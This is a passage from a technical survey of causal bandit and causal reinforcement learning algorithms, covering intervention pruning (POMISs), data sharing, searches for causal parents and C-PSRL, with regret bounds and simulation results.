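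In the third row of the table, the purchase and the email share a hidden cause, so both are in the territory. The border is the instruction, which is therefore a POMIS. To find the others, the procedure removes all arrows into some chosen variables, including those from hidden causes, and then finds the territory and border again. If it removes the arrows into the email, the territory contains only the purchase and the border is the email, so the email is also a POMIS. Lee and Bareinboim prove that a set is a POMIS exactly when it is the border once the arrows into it are removed. Doing nothing means intervening on the empty set, which removes no arrows. In the third row, the border is then still the instruction, so doing nothing is not a POMIS.

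The time needed to check every subset grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the paper also gives an algorithm that skips subsets whose answers follow from those already checked. In a graph with five settable variables, it examines four versions of the graph instead of 32.

They compared four ways of choosing the interventions that an ordinary bandit algorithm may use. Each entry gives the number of interventions, then the average regret over 300 runs.

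| Graph | All combinations | Minimal sets | POMISs | Always set everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables, no hidden common causes (1,000 steps) | 81; 72 | 49; 48 | 4; 3 | 16; 12 |
| Two variables, as in the third row above (1,000 steps) | 9; 42.9 | 5; 21.4 | 4; 16.1 | 4; 272.1 |
| Five variables, two hidden common causes (10,000 steps) | 243; 1,469 | 75; 472 | 16; 91 | 32; 2,785 |

The first row uses a version of UCB, and the other two use Thompson sampling. Regret was roughly proportional to the number of suboptimal interventions, except when there were hidden common causes and the learner always set every variable.

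The probabilities in the second graph explain that learner's regret of 272. In the email story, the employee knows the customer's taste and, under the better instruction, matches it 89% of the time. Customers buy with probability 0.85 if the email matches their taste and 0.15 if it doesn't, so this instruction earns 0.89 × 0.85 + 0.11 × 0.15 = 0.773 per step. An agent that picks the email itself can match at most 51% of customers and earns 0.507, so it loses 0.266 per step, or 266 over 1,000 steps. More data wouldn't reduce this loss, because the best intervention isn't among the agent's options. The rest of its regret comes from exploration.

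An agent with the wrong graph can make the same mistake. If it overlooked the hidden cause in this example, it would conclude that only setting the email is worthwhile. The full set of nine interventions would have been safer, since with it the agent would have found the better instruction eventually. (How to find the right variables without a known graph is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

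Pruning also has a limit. When the agent can set every variable, the set of all parents is always a POMIS, so at least Z interventions remain.

### Variables that the agent cannot set

Lee and Bareinboim's follow-up, *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables* (2018), covers graphs where the agent can set only some of the variables. In its example, diet influences cholesterol, cholesterol influences heart failure, and diet and heart failure share a hidden cause. If the agent could set both diet and cholesterol, the POMISs would be the empty set (doing nothing) and cholesterol alone, so the agent would have three interventions to consider instead of nine.

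But a doctor can't set a patient's cholesterol directly. Deleting cholesterol from the list would leave doing nothing as the only option, although changing the patient's diet might well help. Diet was left off the original list because setting cholesterol is always at least as good, but that doesn't justify leaving it off when cholesterol can't be set.

The solution is to remove cholesterol from the graph before looking for POMISs, and to replace the path through it with an arrow from diet to heart failure. In general, two remaining variables get an arrow if a path of arrows connects them through removed variables. They get a hidden common cause if one hidden variable influences both, either directly or through removed variables. Lee and Bareinboim prove that the POMISs of the smaller graph are exactly the sets worth trying. In this example, that leaves three interventions, which are doing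 nothing and setting diet to either of its two values.

Applying the same method to the running example shows why pruning can't replace C-UCBVI. The agent can set three four-valued features but not the outcome's three binary parents. When the method removes those parents from the graph, the features become the outcome's parents. If there are no hidden common causes, the agent should set all three features, which reduces the 125 interventions to 64. The graph alone can't rule out any more, because any of the 64 might be the best. C-UCBVI keeps all 64 but shares data between them through the eight assignments of values to the binary parents.

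### Pruning compared with sharing data

The agent prunes interventions before the first trial and needs no probabilities to do so. Sharing data can help even when there is nothing to prune, because it lets the agent learn about one intervention from the results of another.

In the diet example, patients whose diet the doctor leaves alone provide information about what would happen if the doctor set it. Their records show how cholesterol varies with diet and, among people with the same diet, how heart failure varies with cholesterol. With d for diet and c for cholesterol, the front-door formula combines the two:

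$$P(\text{heart failure}\,|\,do(d)) = \sum_c P(c|d) \sum_{d'} P(\text{heart failure}\,|\,c,d')\,P(d')$$

Lee and Bareinboim give an algorithm that searches for such formulas for any known graph and any collection of interventions. The agent may then have several estimates of an intervention's expected reward, one from the average reward observed under that intervention and one from each formula. It resamples its data many times to see how much the estimates vary, then weights them to make the combined estimate as precise as possible.

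Their simulations separate the effects of pruning and sharing. The table gives the average regret of Thompson sampling after 10,000 steps.

| Graph | Interventions before and after pruning | No pruning | Pruning | Pruning and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet example | 3 → 3 | 44 | 44 | 29 |
| Four variables | 9 → 5 | 183 | 94 | 50 |
| Six variables | 27 → 15 | 313 | 162 | 122 |

In the diet example, the agent could set only one variable, so there was nothing to prune and sharing accounts for the whole reduction in regret. Sharing helped less in the six-variable graph than in the four-variable one. The larger graph's formulas involve more variables, and the agent can't use a formula until it has seen every combination of values the formula requires. In a later simulation with a UCB agent on the same six-variable graph, Bareinboim and colleagues found that pruning reduced regret from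 656 to 359, and adding sharing reduced it to 281.

Lee and Bareinboim don't prove a regret bound for the version that shares data. For pruning alone, the usual bounds apply, with A replaced by the number of interventions left after pruning.

### Policies that observe before they act

So far the agent has chosen an intervention without observing anything first. If it can see a customer's status before acting, it must also decide which observations to base each action on.

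An example by Bareinboim and colleagues shows that intervening on every variable can be a mistake. A shop has equal numbers of loyal and new customers. Loyal customers buy anything, while new customers buy only if the product suits their taste. The employee can see a customer's taste, but the agent can't. The employee works from a form, picking the right product if the form matches the customer's status and the wrong one otherwise. Without intervention, 20% of the forms are wrong.

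| What the agent sets, knowing the customer's status | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| The form and the product | 0.75 |
| Only the form | 1.00 |

An agent that sets the product has to guess new customers' taste, and it guesses right half the time. If it only corrects the form, it makes full use of the employee's knowledge.

*Online Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Policy Scopes* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a learning algorithm for such problems. A policy scope lists the variables an agent sets and what it observes before setting each one. A mixed policy scope is a collection of these scopes. In the paper's main example, a physician treats alcohol use disorder with medication, behavioural therapy or both, depending on the patient's condition.

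A standard bandit algorithm could treat every policy as a separate action. If the condition has ten values and each treatment has two options, there are 2¹⁰ policies for medication, 2¹⁰ for therapy and 2²⁰ for the two combined, or about a million in total.

The proposed algorithm, CAUSAL-UCB*, instead learns how the variables respond to each other. It groups variables linked by hidden common causes into blocks. Given the values of the variables outside a block, the block behaves the same way however the policy chose those values, so the agent can combine data from all policies that don't intervene on the block's own variables. The agent then finds which model consistent with the data allows the highest reward, and follows the best policy for that model.

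Its regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\Delta\sqrt{MT}\right)$$

where M is the number of scopes and T counts episodes. For each scope, the algorithm adds up a term for every relevant variable, namely the square root of the number of value combinations it must track for that variable. Δ is the largest of these sums, so regret depends on the scope with the largest state-action space, not on the number of policies.

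If the remaining variables in the treatment example have two values each, the factor multiplying √T in the causal bound is less than 50, compared with about 1,025 for a standard learner. But if the patient's condition also has only two values, there are 24 policies, and the standard factor falls to 4.9, below the causal factor of about 20. As with C-UCBVI, the causal bound is better only when the standard learner has very many actions to choose from.

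CAUSAL-UCB* is hard to run because it has to search over all plausible models. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore also propose CAUSAL-TS*, which uses Thompson sampling. They prove that simple hidden causes are enough to reproduce every policy's effect, even if the true ones are arbitrarily complicated. In the treatment example with two-valued variables, two hidden causes are enough, one with eight possible values and one with 48. The regret of CAUSAL-TS*, averaged over its prior distribution of models, has a bound of the same order as the bound for CAUSAL-UCB*.

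Zhang and Bareinboim compared pruning with sharing in simulations on three graphs with two-valued variables. They ran CAUSAL-TS* and ordinary Thompson sampling, each with and without unnecessary scopes. Pruning helped only on the third graph, where using both treatments is never better than using the right one alone; the other two had no unnecessary scopes to remove. CAUSAL-TS* had the lowest regret on all three graphs, including the treatment example with 24 policies, where its regret bound is worse than the standard one.

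### Two-stage causal MDPs

*Intervention Efficient Algorithm for Two-Stage Causal MDPs* (Madhavan, Maiti and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that acts twice. For example, a doctor might first recommend a change in lifestyle, see how the patient's symptoms develop, and then choose a medicine. The lifestyle recommendation affects which state the patient reaches, and the choice of medicine affects whether the patient recovers.

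Every state has n two-valued variables that vary independently. The agent can set one of them or do nothing, so it has 2n + 1 options. It observes all the variables each time. Because the variables have no common causes, seeing one take a value is as informative as setting it to that value. The agent therefore learns about frequent values by doing nothing, and needs separate trials only for rare ones.

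The paper measures the number of rare values in a state with m. It sorts the probabilities of each variable's rarer value from smallest to largest, and m is the last position j at which the probability is below 1/j. If ten of 25 variables never take the value 1 on their own and the others take it half the time, m is 10.

The agent has T practice rounds and must then commit to a policy. Its simple regret is the expected difference in value between the best policy and the one it chose. Losses during practice don't count, so the measure suits a clinical simulator but is less suitable for a marketer who loses sales during the experiment.

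The algorithm spends a third of the rounds learning where the first decision leads, a third finding out which values are rare, and a third estimating rewards. In the last part, it chooses its first-stage interventions so that it visits each second-stage state often enough. Its simple regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max(\lambda,\; m_0/p_+)}{T}}$$

up to logarithms. Here m₀ is the value of m for the starting state, and p₊ is the smallest nonzero probability of moving from there to a second-stage state. The quantity λ describes how hard it is to collect enough data in the second stage. If the agent can choose which state it reaches, λ is the sum of the m values of those states. Madhavan and colleagues prove that for some problems of this kind no algorithm can do better than order √(λ/T).

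The experiment had 25 second-stage states with 51 interventions each, or 1,275 combinations, while λ ranged from 50 to 625. The algorithm found better policies than one that tried all interventions equally often, although that is a weak baseline. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because even without its constants and logarithms it requires about 1.8 million rounds for these transition probabilities, and the experiment ran for at most 25,000.

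### Several objectives

A company may care about complaints as well as sales. With two objectives, often no single intervention is best for both, so the company has to choose from a set of reasonable compromises.

*Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) shows that finding this set requires considering random choices between interventions. In one of its examples, adapted here to email marketing, half of customers are interested in a product. Staff email every uninterested customer but only half of the interested ones. Interested customers buy if they get the email, and everyone who gets it complains.

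| Intervention | Chance of a purchase | Chance of no complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Email nobody | 0 | 1 |
| Email everybody | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leave it to the staff | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Neither of the first two options beats leaving the decision to the staff on both objectives. But if the agent emails a random two-thirds of customers, both chances are 1/3, so leaving it to the staff is never a good compromise.

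Elahi and colleagues tested an algorithm that drops an intervention once the data show that some mixture of others is better on every objective. Over 25,000 steps, it dropped the staff option in all 50 runs, after about 12,900 steps on average. A version that compared interventions only in pairs never dropped it. Each use of that option adds 1/12 to regret as the paper measures it. The second version used it in a third of all steps, which added 694 to its regret. The first version's regret was 359.

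Having several objectives also changes which sets of variables are worth considering. Suppose that not intervening might be best for sales because of a hidden common cause, but one variable affects customer ratings and not sales. The agent should always set that variable, because its best value does at least as well on ratings as not intervening, without affecting sales. Not intervening is therefore not worth considering, although it would be if only sales mattered.

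An earlier extension of POMISs to several objectives (Bhatija and colleagues, 2025) keeps doing nothing as an option worth trying in such cases. It builds one territory around all the rewards, so a hidden cause that matters only for sales also protects variables that matter only for ratings. Elahi and colleagues instead protect a variable only if it shares a hidden cause with a reward that it influences. They remove the protected variables from the graph and repeat the check until none are left. The parents of the rewards in the final graph form one of the sets worth trying, and the other sets come from repeating the procedure after removing arrows, as before.

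The paper proves that this method finds all the necessary sets and no others. In one example with four binary variables, it leaves two sets of three variables each, which allow 16 interventions. The earlier method left 26 interventions, some of them on only one or two variables. With several objectives, the agent may therefore have fewer sets to choose from but have to intervene on more variables at once.

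## Learning when the parents are unknown

The methods described so far require the agent to know which variables are the parents, or to have a causal graph that shows them. Without that information, the agent can first run experiments to find the parents, or it can try to earn a high reward without finding them. Most research on this question concerns bandits in which the agent can set the parents itself, which it can't do in a causal MDP.

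### Searching for the parents first

Suppose a marketer has N email settings, each with ℓ values, and can change only one at a time. Only one setting, the parent, affects sales directly. Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2021), in *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure*, studied such problems without hidden common causes. The marketer has Nℓ possible interventions. If the marketer knew the parent, only ℓ of them would be worth trying, and the worst-case regret over T rounds would fall from order √(NℓT) to √(ℓT).

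Their algorithm, CN-UCB, relies on the fact that setting a variable can change the reward only if that variable is the parent or lies upstream of it. If the graph is a tree, the agent starts with a variable near the middle and checks whether the reward responds. Each round of tests rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so the number of rounds grows only with log N. The agent has to know which variables are linked, but not which way all the arrows point. Its regret is at most

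$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{\ell\, d\,(\log N)^2}{g^2} + \sqrt{\ell T}\right)$$

Here d is the largest number of links any variable has, and g is the size of the smallest effect the agent must be able to detect, either of one variable on the next or of an upstream variable on the reward.

The search can take many rounds of testing. With 100 two-valued variables, at most three links each, effects of at least 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in the proof allows for about 2.2 million. If each of these rounds had the maximum regret of 1, the search would lower total regret only after about 30 billion rounds, ignoring constants.

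Lu and her co-authors also prove that the agent needs detectable effects. If either kind of effect can be arbitrarily small, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of Ω(√(NℓT)), the same rate as a learner that ignores causal structure. The search saves time because testing one variable also gives information about the variables downstream. If the downstream effects are too small to detect, the agent has to test every variable separately.

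RAPS, short for randomized parent search, doesn't need to know the links. Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, describe it as follows for a single parent:

1. Pick a random candidate and set it to each of its values many times.
2. If the reward changes, keep only the other candidates that changed too, since the parent is either one of them or the variable just tested.
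3. If the reward doesn't change, discard the tested variable and every candidate that changed with it.
4. Repeat until no candidates remain. The parent is the last tested variable that affected the reward.

The number of variables the agent must test depends on the graph. In a chain of 100 variables with the parent at the start, RAPS tests about six on average. With 100 unconnected variables, it tests about 50, because each test rules out only one candidate. Konobeev and colleagues give an exact formula for this average and prove that no algorithm limited to single-variable interventions can do better.

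If the reward has several parents, RAPS finds one with no other parent downstream of it, holds it fixed, and searches again for the next. It may have to repeat its tests for every setting of the parents it has already found, so the bound on the length of its search contains a factor of ℓ^(p+1). The length also grows like 1/g², which Konobeev and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

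### Searching when there are hidden common causes

With hidden common causes, the best intervention may be on variables further upstream than the parents, so the agent has to find all the sets worth trying (the POMISs). Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits*, show that to do this it must learn the arrows among the reward's ancestors (the variables with a path of arrows to the reward) and every hidden cause that the reward shares with an ancestor. If it misses one of these, it overlooks at least one set that might be the best, and for some probability distributions its regret is linear.

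Hidden causes shared by two ancestors matter only in some positions in the graph. With 20 ancestors, the agent has to check between 20 and 210 pairs of variables, depending on its structure.

To test a pair of variables for a hidden common cause, the agent holds the other parents of both variables fixed. It then compares the second variable's distribution when the first happens to take a value with its distribution when the agent sets the first to that value. If the distributions differ, the two variables share a hidden common cause.

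Checking for hidden causes takes far more data than finding the arrows, because the agent has to wait for rare values to occur on their own. In the simulations by Elahi and colleagues, the smallest effects are 0.01 and the rarest values have a probability of 0.05. With these settings, one such check takes roughly 40 times as many observations as one test of whether a variable is an ancestor.

The simulations ran for around 100 million rounds. Ten two-valued variables allow only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 interventions, and an agent could try each about 1,700 times in that many rounds. With 20 variables there are 3.5 billion interventions, so an agent needs some kind of search. Partial discovery needed fewer rounds than learning every hidden cause, but its advantage shrank as hidden causes became more common.

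### High rewards that reveal nothing

RAPS and partial discovery both finish searching before they start maximizing rewards. Shahverdikondori and colleagues show that when there are no hidden common causes, finding the parents can conflict with keeping regret low.

The example works for any number of variables. Suppose there are eight binary variables, of which three are the parents, and three can be set at a time. Every variable is 0 by default. When the first three are all 1, they cause the other five to become 1. The expected reward is 1 if all three parents are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any three of the eight variables could be the parents, so there are 56 possibilities.

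| Variables set to 1 | Reward if the parents are 1, 2 and 3 | Reward if the parents are 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Any other three | 0 | 0 |

Setting the first three variables to 1 turns all eight to 1. The agent then gets the full reward whichever variables are the parents, so it has no regret but learns nothing about the parents. To test whether the parents are variables 4, 5 and 6, it has to set those three to 1, and it gets no reward if the parents are the first three.

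If an agent tries all interventions equally often, its probability of misidentifying the parents shrinks exponentially in T, but its regret is proportional to T. More generally, if the error probability shrinks like exp(−T^α), regret must be at least of order T^α.

The proof is based on counting trials. The rewards are noisy, with a variance of 1, so after n trials of a suspected set the error probability is at least ¼ exp(−n/2). Reducing it to one in a million takes about 25 trials of each of the 55 other sets. If the parents are the first three variables, each of these trials adds 1 to the regret, for a total of about 1,370.

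Despite this conflict, when α = ½, regret can stay at the usual √T rate while the error probability shrinks like exp(−√T). The agent can therefore become almost certain of the parents, though not at the fastest possible rate. In this example, however, it can earn the full reward without knowing the parents, so any regret it incurs to identify them is wasted.

Shahverdikondori and colleagues note that their example is deliberately extreme. If every variable sometimes changes on its own, an agent that always takes the best intervention still sees some variables change without any effect on the reward. It learns that they aren't parents without having to try worse interventions, so the trade-off is weaker.

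### How regret depends on the intervention size

Shahverdikondori and colleagues also give a more general reason to skip the search. An agent that can set many variables at once can easily find a good intervention by chance.

If an intervention may set at most b of the N variables and there are no hidden common causes, some intervention on exactly b variables is always at least as good as every smaller one. The agent can therefore ignore the smaller ones, which leaves ℓ^b × C(N,b) interventions, where C(N,b) is the number of ways to choose b variables out of N.

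Suppose b is at least p, the number of parents. Any intervention that gives all the parents their best values is optimal, whatever else it sets. A random choice of b variables includes all the parents with probability C(b,p)/C(N,p), and random values for the parents are the best ones with probability at least 1/ℓ^p. So at least one intervention is optimal out of every

$$\ell^p\,\frac{C(N,p)}{C(b,p)}$$

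This is in effect the number of interventions that the agent has to choose from. If it knows p, it can use a simple algorithm:

1. Draw a random subset of interventions, ln √T times as many as the effective number (or take all of them if there are fewer).
2. Run UCB on this subset and ignore every other intervention.

The subset misses all the optimal interventions with probability at most 1/√T. Even if the agent then loses the maximum of T, this adds only √T to its expected regret. Its worst-case regret is therefore

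$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{T\,\ell^p\,\frac{C(N,p)}{C(b,p)}}\right)$$

No algorithm can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors if ℓ is at least proportional to p. The upper and lower bounds can differ more when variables have few values. With N = 20, b = 10, p = 5 and two values per variable, they differ by a factor of about 5.7. The lower bound holds even for an agent that knows every arrow in the graph except those into the reward, so knowing the rest of the graph helps little in the worst case.

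If the agent can set all the variables, b = N and the fraction C(N,p)/C(b,p) is 1. The regret is then Õ(√(ℓ^p T)), or Õ(√(ZT)), the same rate as for an agent that knows the parents and tries only their ℓ^p settings. Every intervention sets the parents, so one in ℓ^p gives them their best values, and the agent doesn't need to know which of the variables it set affected the reward.

The factor ℓ^p remains in every case. Malek, Aglietti and Chiappa (2023), in *Additive Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph*, prove that any algorithm must depend exponentially on the number of parents. They avoid this by assuming that the reward is a sum of separate contributions, one from each parent.

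If b is smaller than p, the agent can't set all the parents at once. In the worst case, only b of them have a noticeable effect, and a single combination of b variables and values is better than the others. No algorithm can then beat trying all the size-b interventions, again up to constant and logarithmic factors if ℓ is large enough.

The table shows the numbers for eight variables with three values each.

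| Intervention size b | Interventions on b variables | Effective number, one parent | Effective number, three parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 1,512 | 8 | 1,512 |
| 6 | 20,412 | 4 | 76 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 3 | 27 |

With one parent and b = 3, there are 1,512 interventions, but one in eight is optimal. Standard UCB would spend 15% of a 10,000-round task trying each intervention once. The random-subset algorithm draws 37 interventions, and the chance that none of them is optimal is about 0.7%. With b = 6, there are 20,412 interventions, so standard UCB can't try each one even once in 10,000 rounds, while the random-subset algorithm needs to draw only 19.

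With three parents and b = 3, the agent gains nothing from random sampling, because an intervention has to set the right three variables to the right values.

### When the number of parents is unknown too

The random-subset algorithm requires the value of p to determine how many interventions to draw. Assuming the largest possible value, p = b, is safe, but the agent then has to consider all the interventions.

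No algorithm can match the known-p regret rates for every number of parents p at once. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that when the agent can set all the variables, the product of its worst-case regrets with p₁ parents and with a larger number p₂ must be at least of order Tℓ^p₂. Ignoring constants, with T = 10,000 and ℓ = 3, an agent that knows p has a regret of about 173 for one parent and 900 for four. An agent that doesn't know p but achieves 173 for one parent has a worst-case regret of at least about 4,700 for four.

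The second algorithm reaches this limit, up to logarithmic factors, when b = N. In each new phase, it randomly draws half as many interventions as in the last and runs for twice as many rounds. In this example, it would run UCB on 128 interventions for 768 rounds, then on a new draw of 64 for 1,536 rounds, on 32 for 3,072 rounds, and on 16 for the remaining 4,624.

With one parent, even the draw of 16 almost certainly includes an optimal intervention. With four parents, only one intervention in 81 is sure to be optimal, so the first draw has about an 80% chance of including one and the last about 18%. After each phase, the agent therefore gets the extra option of repeating a randomly chosen action from that phase. If a later draw turns out badly, it can still do about as well as it did on average in the earlier phase.

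### The simulations

Shahverdikondori and colleagues tested their methods for 10,000 rounds on random causal graphs with eight three-valued variables and one parent, averaging over 100 runs. For b = 3 and b = 6, both methods had less than a twentieth of the regret of RAPS and standard UCB.

The simulations used modified versions of the algorithms in the theorems. The modified random-subset algorithm counts each reward as evidence about every intervention that matches the values it observed, even if it didn't set those values. Shahverdikondori and colleagues acknowledge that treating observations as interventions can cause high regret on some problems. The modified phased algorithm reuses data from earlier phases and keeps the interventions with the best averages instead of drawing new ones at random. Some of the improvement may come from these changes.

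The comparison also put the older methods at a disadvantage. With b = 6, standard UCB spends the whole task trying new interventions, so it never repeats a good one. The simulation draws the expected reward for each of the parent's three values at random between 0 and 1, so the best value earns 0.75 on average and a random choice earns about 0.5. UCB should therefore lose about 0.25 per round, or 2,500 in total.

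RAPS probably spent much of the task searching, and it would do better in a longer one. The paper gives the number of trials per value as ε log 10 with ε = 0.05, which is less than one trial and must be a misprint. If the intended formula was log(10)/ε², RAPS used about 2,800 rounds for each variable it tested, more than a quarter of the task.

Further simulations varied p and b, and left out RAPS when there was more than one parent. Regret rose with the number of parents and fell when the agent could set more variables at once, as the theory predicts.

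### Why this doesn't settle the causal MDP

Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove worst-case bounds without assuming that effects are large enough to detect. Lu and colleagues' guarantee for CN-UCB requires detectable effects, so the two results are compatible. With b = 1 and one parent, the effective number of interventions is Nℓ, as in Lu and colleagues' lower bound. An agent that can set only one of many variables may still benefit from a search if the effects are strong and the task is long.

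Hidden common causes would undermine the random-subset algorithm because it always sets as many variables as it can. An agent that does this has linear regret in the earlier example of the employee who knows the customer's taste.

The most important difference is that the agent can't set the parents in a causal MDP. When it can set them, random sampling works because many interventions produce the same best parent values and are equally good. In the running example, each of the 64 emails produces the eight parent assignments with its own probabilities, so a single email may be better than all the others, and a random subset would probably miss it. Knowledge of the parents is still useful despite this result, because in the one-step version of the problem, knowing the parents and the marginals reduces worst-case regret from order √(AT) to √(ZT).

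An agent that isn't sure which variables are the parents could treat every plausible candidate as a parent, but Z then grows quickly. If the three binary parents are among ten binary candidates, Z rises from 8 to 1,024, far more than the 64 interventions. The agent also needs the joint distribution of all ten candidates.

### C-PSRL: starting from part of the graph

In problems with several steps, people often know some of the arrows in the causal graph. A doctor may know that blood pressure depends on its previous value and on a certain drug, but not what else affects it. Mutti and colleagues' algorithm, C-PSRL, starts from such a partial graph and learns the rest while it acts. It assumes a factored MDP in which the agent knows some of the variables in each component's scope.

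C-PSRL extends PSRL, the sampling algorithm described earlier, to unknown scopes. Before the first episode, C-PSRL lists all the scopes for each state component that contain the known variables and don't exceed a maximum size k. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a scope for each component, favoring the scopes that fit the data so far.
2. Draw transition probabilities that fit those scopes and the data.
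3. Compute the best policy for the resulting MDP and follow it for one episode.
4. Update the probabilities of the scopes and of the transitions.

Knowing some of the arrows leaves fewer possible scopes. Mutti and colleagues' first experiment has six state variables and three action variables, and a scope can contain up to five of these nine. Each component has 382 possible scopes if the agent knows none of the variables in its scope, but only 64 if it knows two.

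Mutti and colleagues bound the Bayesian regret, which is the average regret over problems drawn from the agent's prior distribution. With D state and action variables in total, m state components, at least η known variables in each scope and K episodes, it is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\left(H^{5/2}\,\ell^{\,1+k/2}\,m + \sqrt{H\,2^{D-\eta}}\right)\sqrt{K}\right)$$

The first term is the regret from learning the transition probabilities, and the second is the regret from learning the scopes. Knowing one more variable per scope reduces the second term by a factor of √2. But in the experiment, H is 100 and each variable has two values, so the first term is about 6.8 million and the second about 113. Going by the bound, knowing part of the graph would barely reduce the regret.

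A newer paper, *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026), proves that the Bayesian regret of unmodified PSRL is at most Õ(√(SAH³K)) for any prior. C-PSRL is PSRL with a prior over graphs as well as probabilities, so this bound should apply to it too. With 64 states and 8 actions, the new bound reduces the factor in front of √K from 6.8 million to about 22,600. However, it doesn't show any benefit from the known arrows, because it is the same for every prior.

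In experiments on randomly generated factored MDPs, C-PSRL had much lower regret over 500 episodes than PSRL without a graph, and came close to a version that knew the whole graph. Mutti and colleagues also tested C-PSRL and PSRL on a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. On a 3 × 3 grid, both algorithms eventually found a good policy. On a 5 × 5 grid, C-PSRL found a good policy within 400 episodes, while PSRL's regret was still growing linearly. These are small problems, and C-PSRL would be hard to run on large ones because it has to solve a factored MDP exactly before every episode.

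C-PSRL also learns about the graph as a by-product. If leaving out any true arrow would lower the best achievable value by more than some fixed amount, then after enough episodes, a graph picked at random from those the algorithm has sampled contains all the true arrows with high probability, though it may also contain false ones. In the example with eight variables, the agent can earn the full reward without knowing the parents, so low regret there doesn't show that it has found them.

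The graphs in C-PSRL connect the current state and action directly to the next state. They have no hidden common causes and lack the causal MDP's middle layer of parent variables. In the earlier patient example, C-PSRL would have to include all eight treatment variables in every organ's scope, even if it discovered the graph perfectly.
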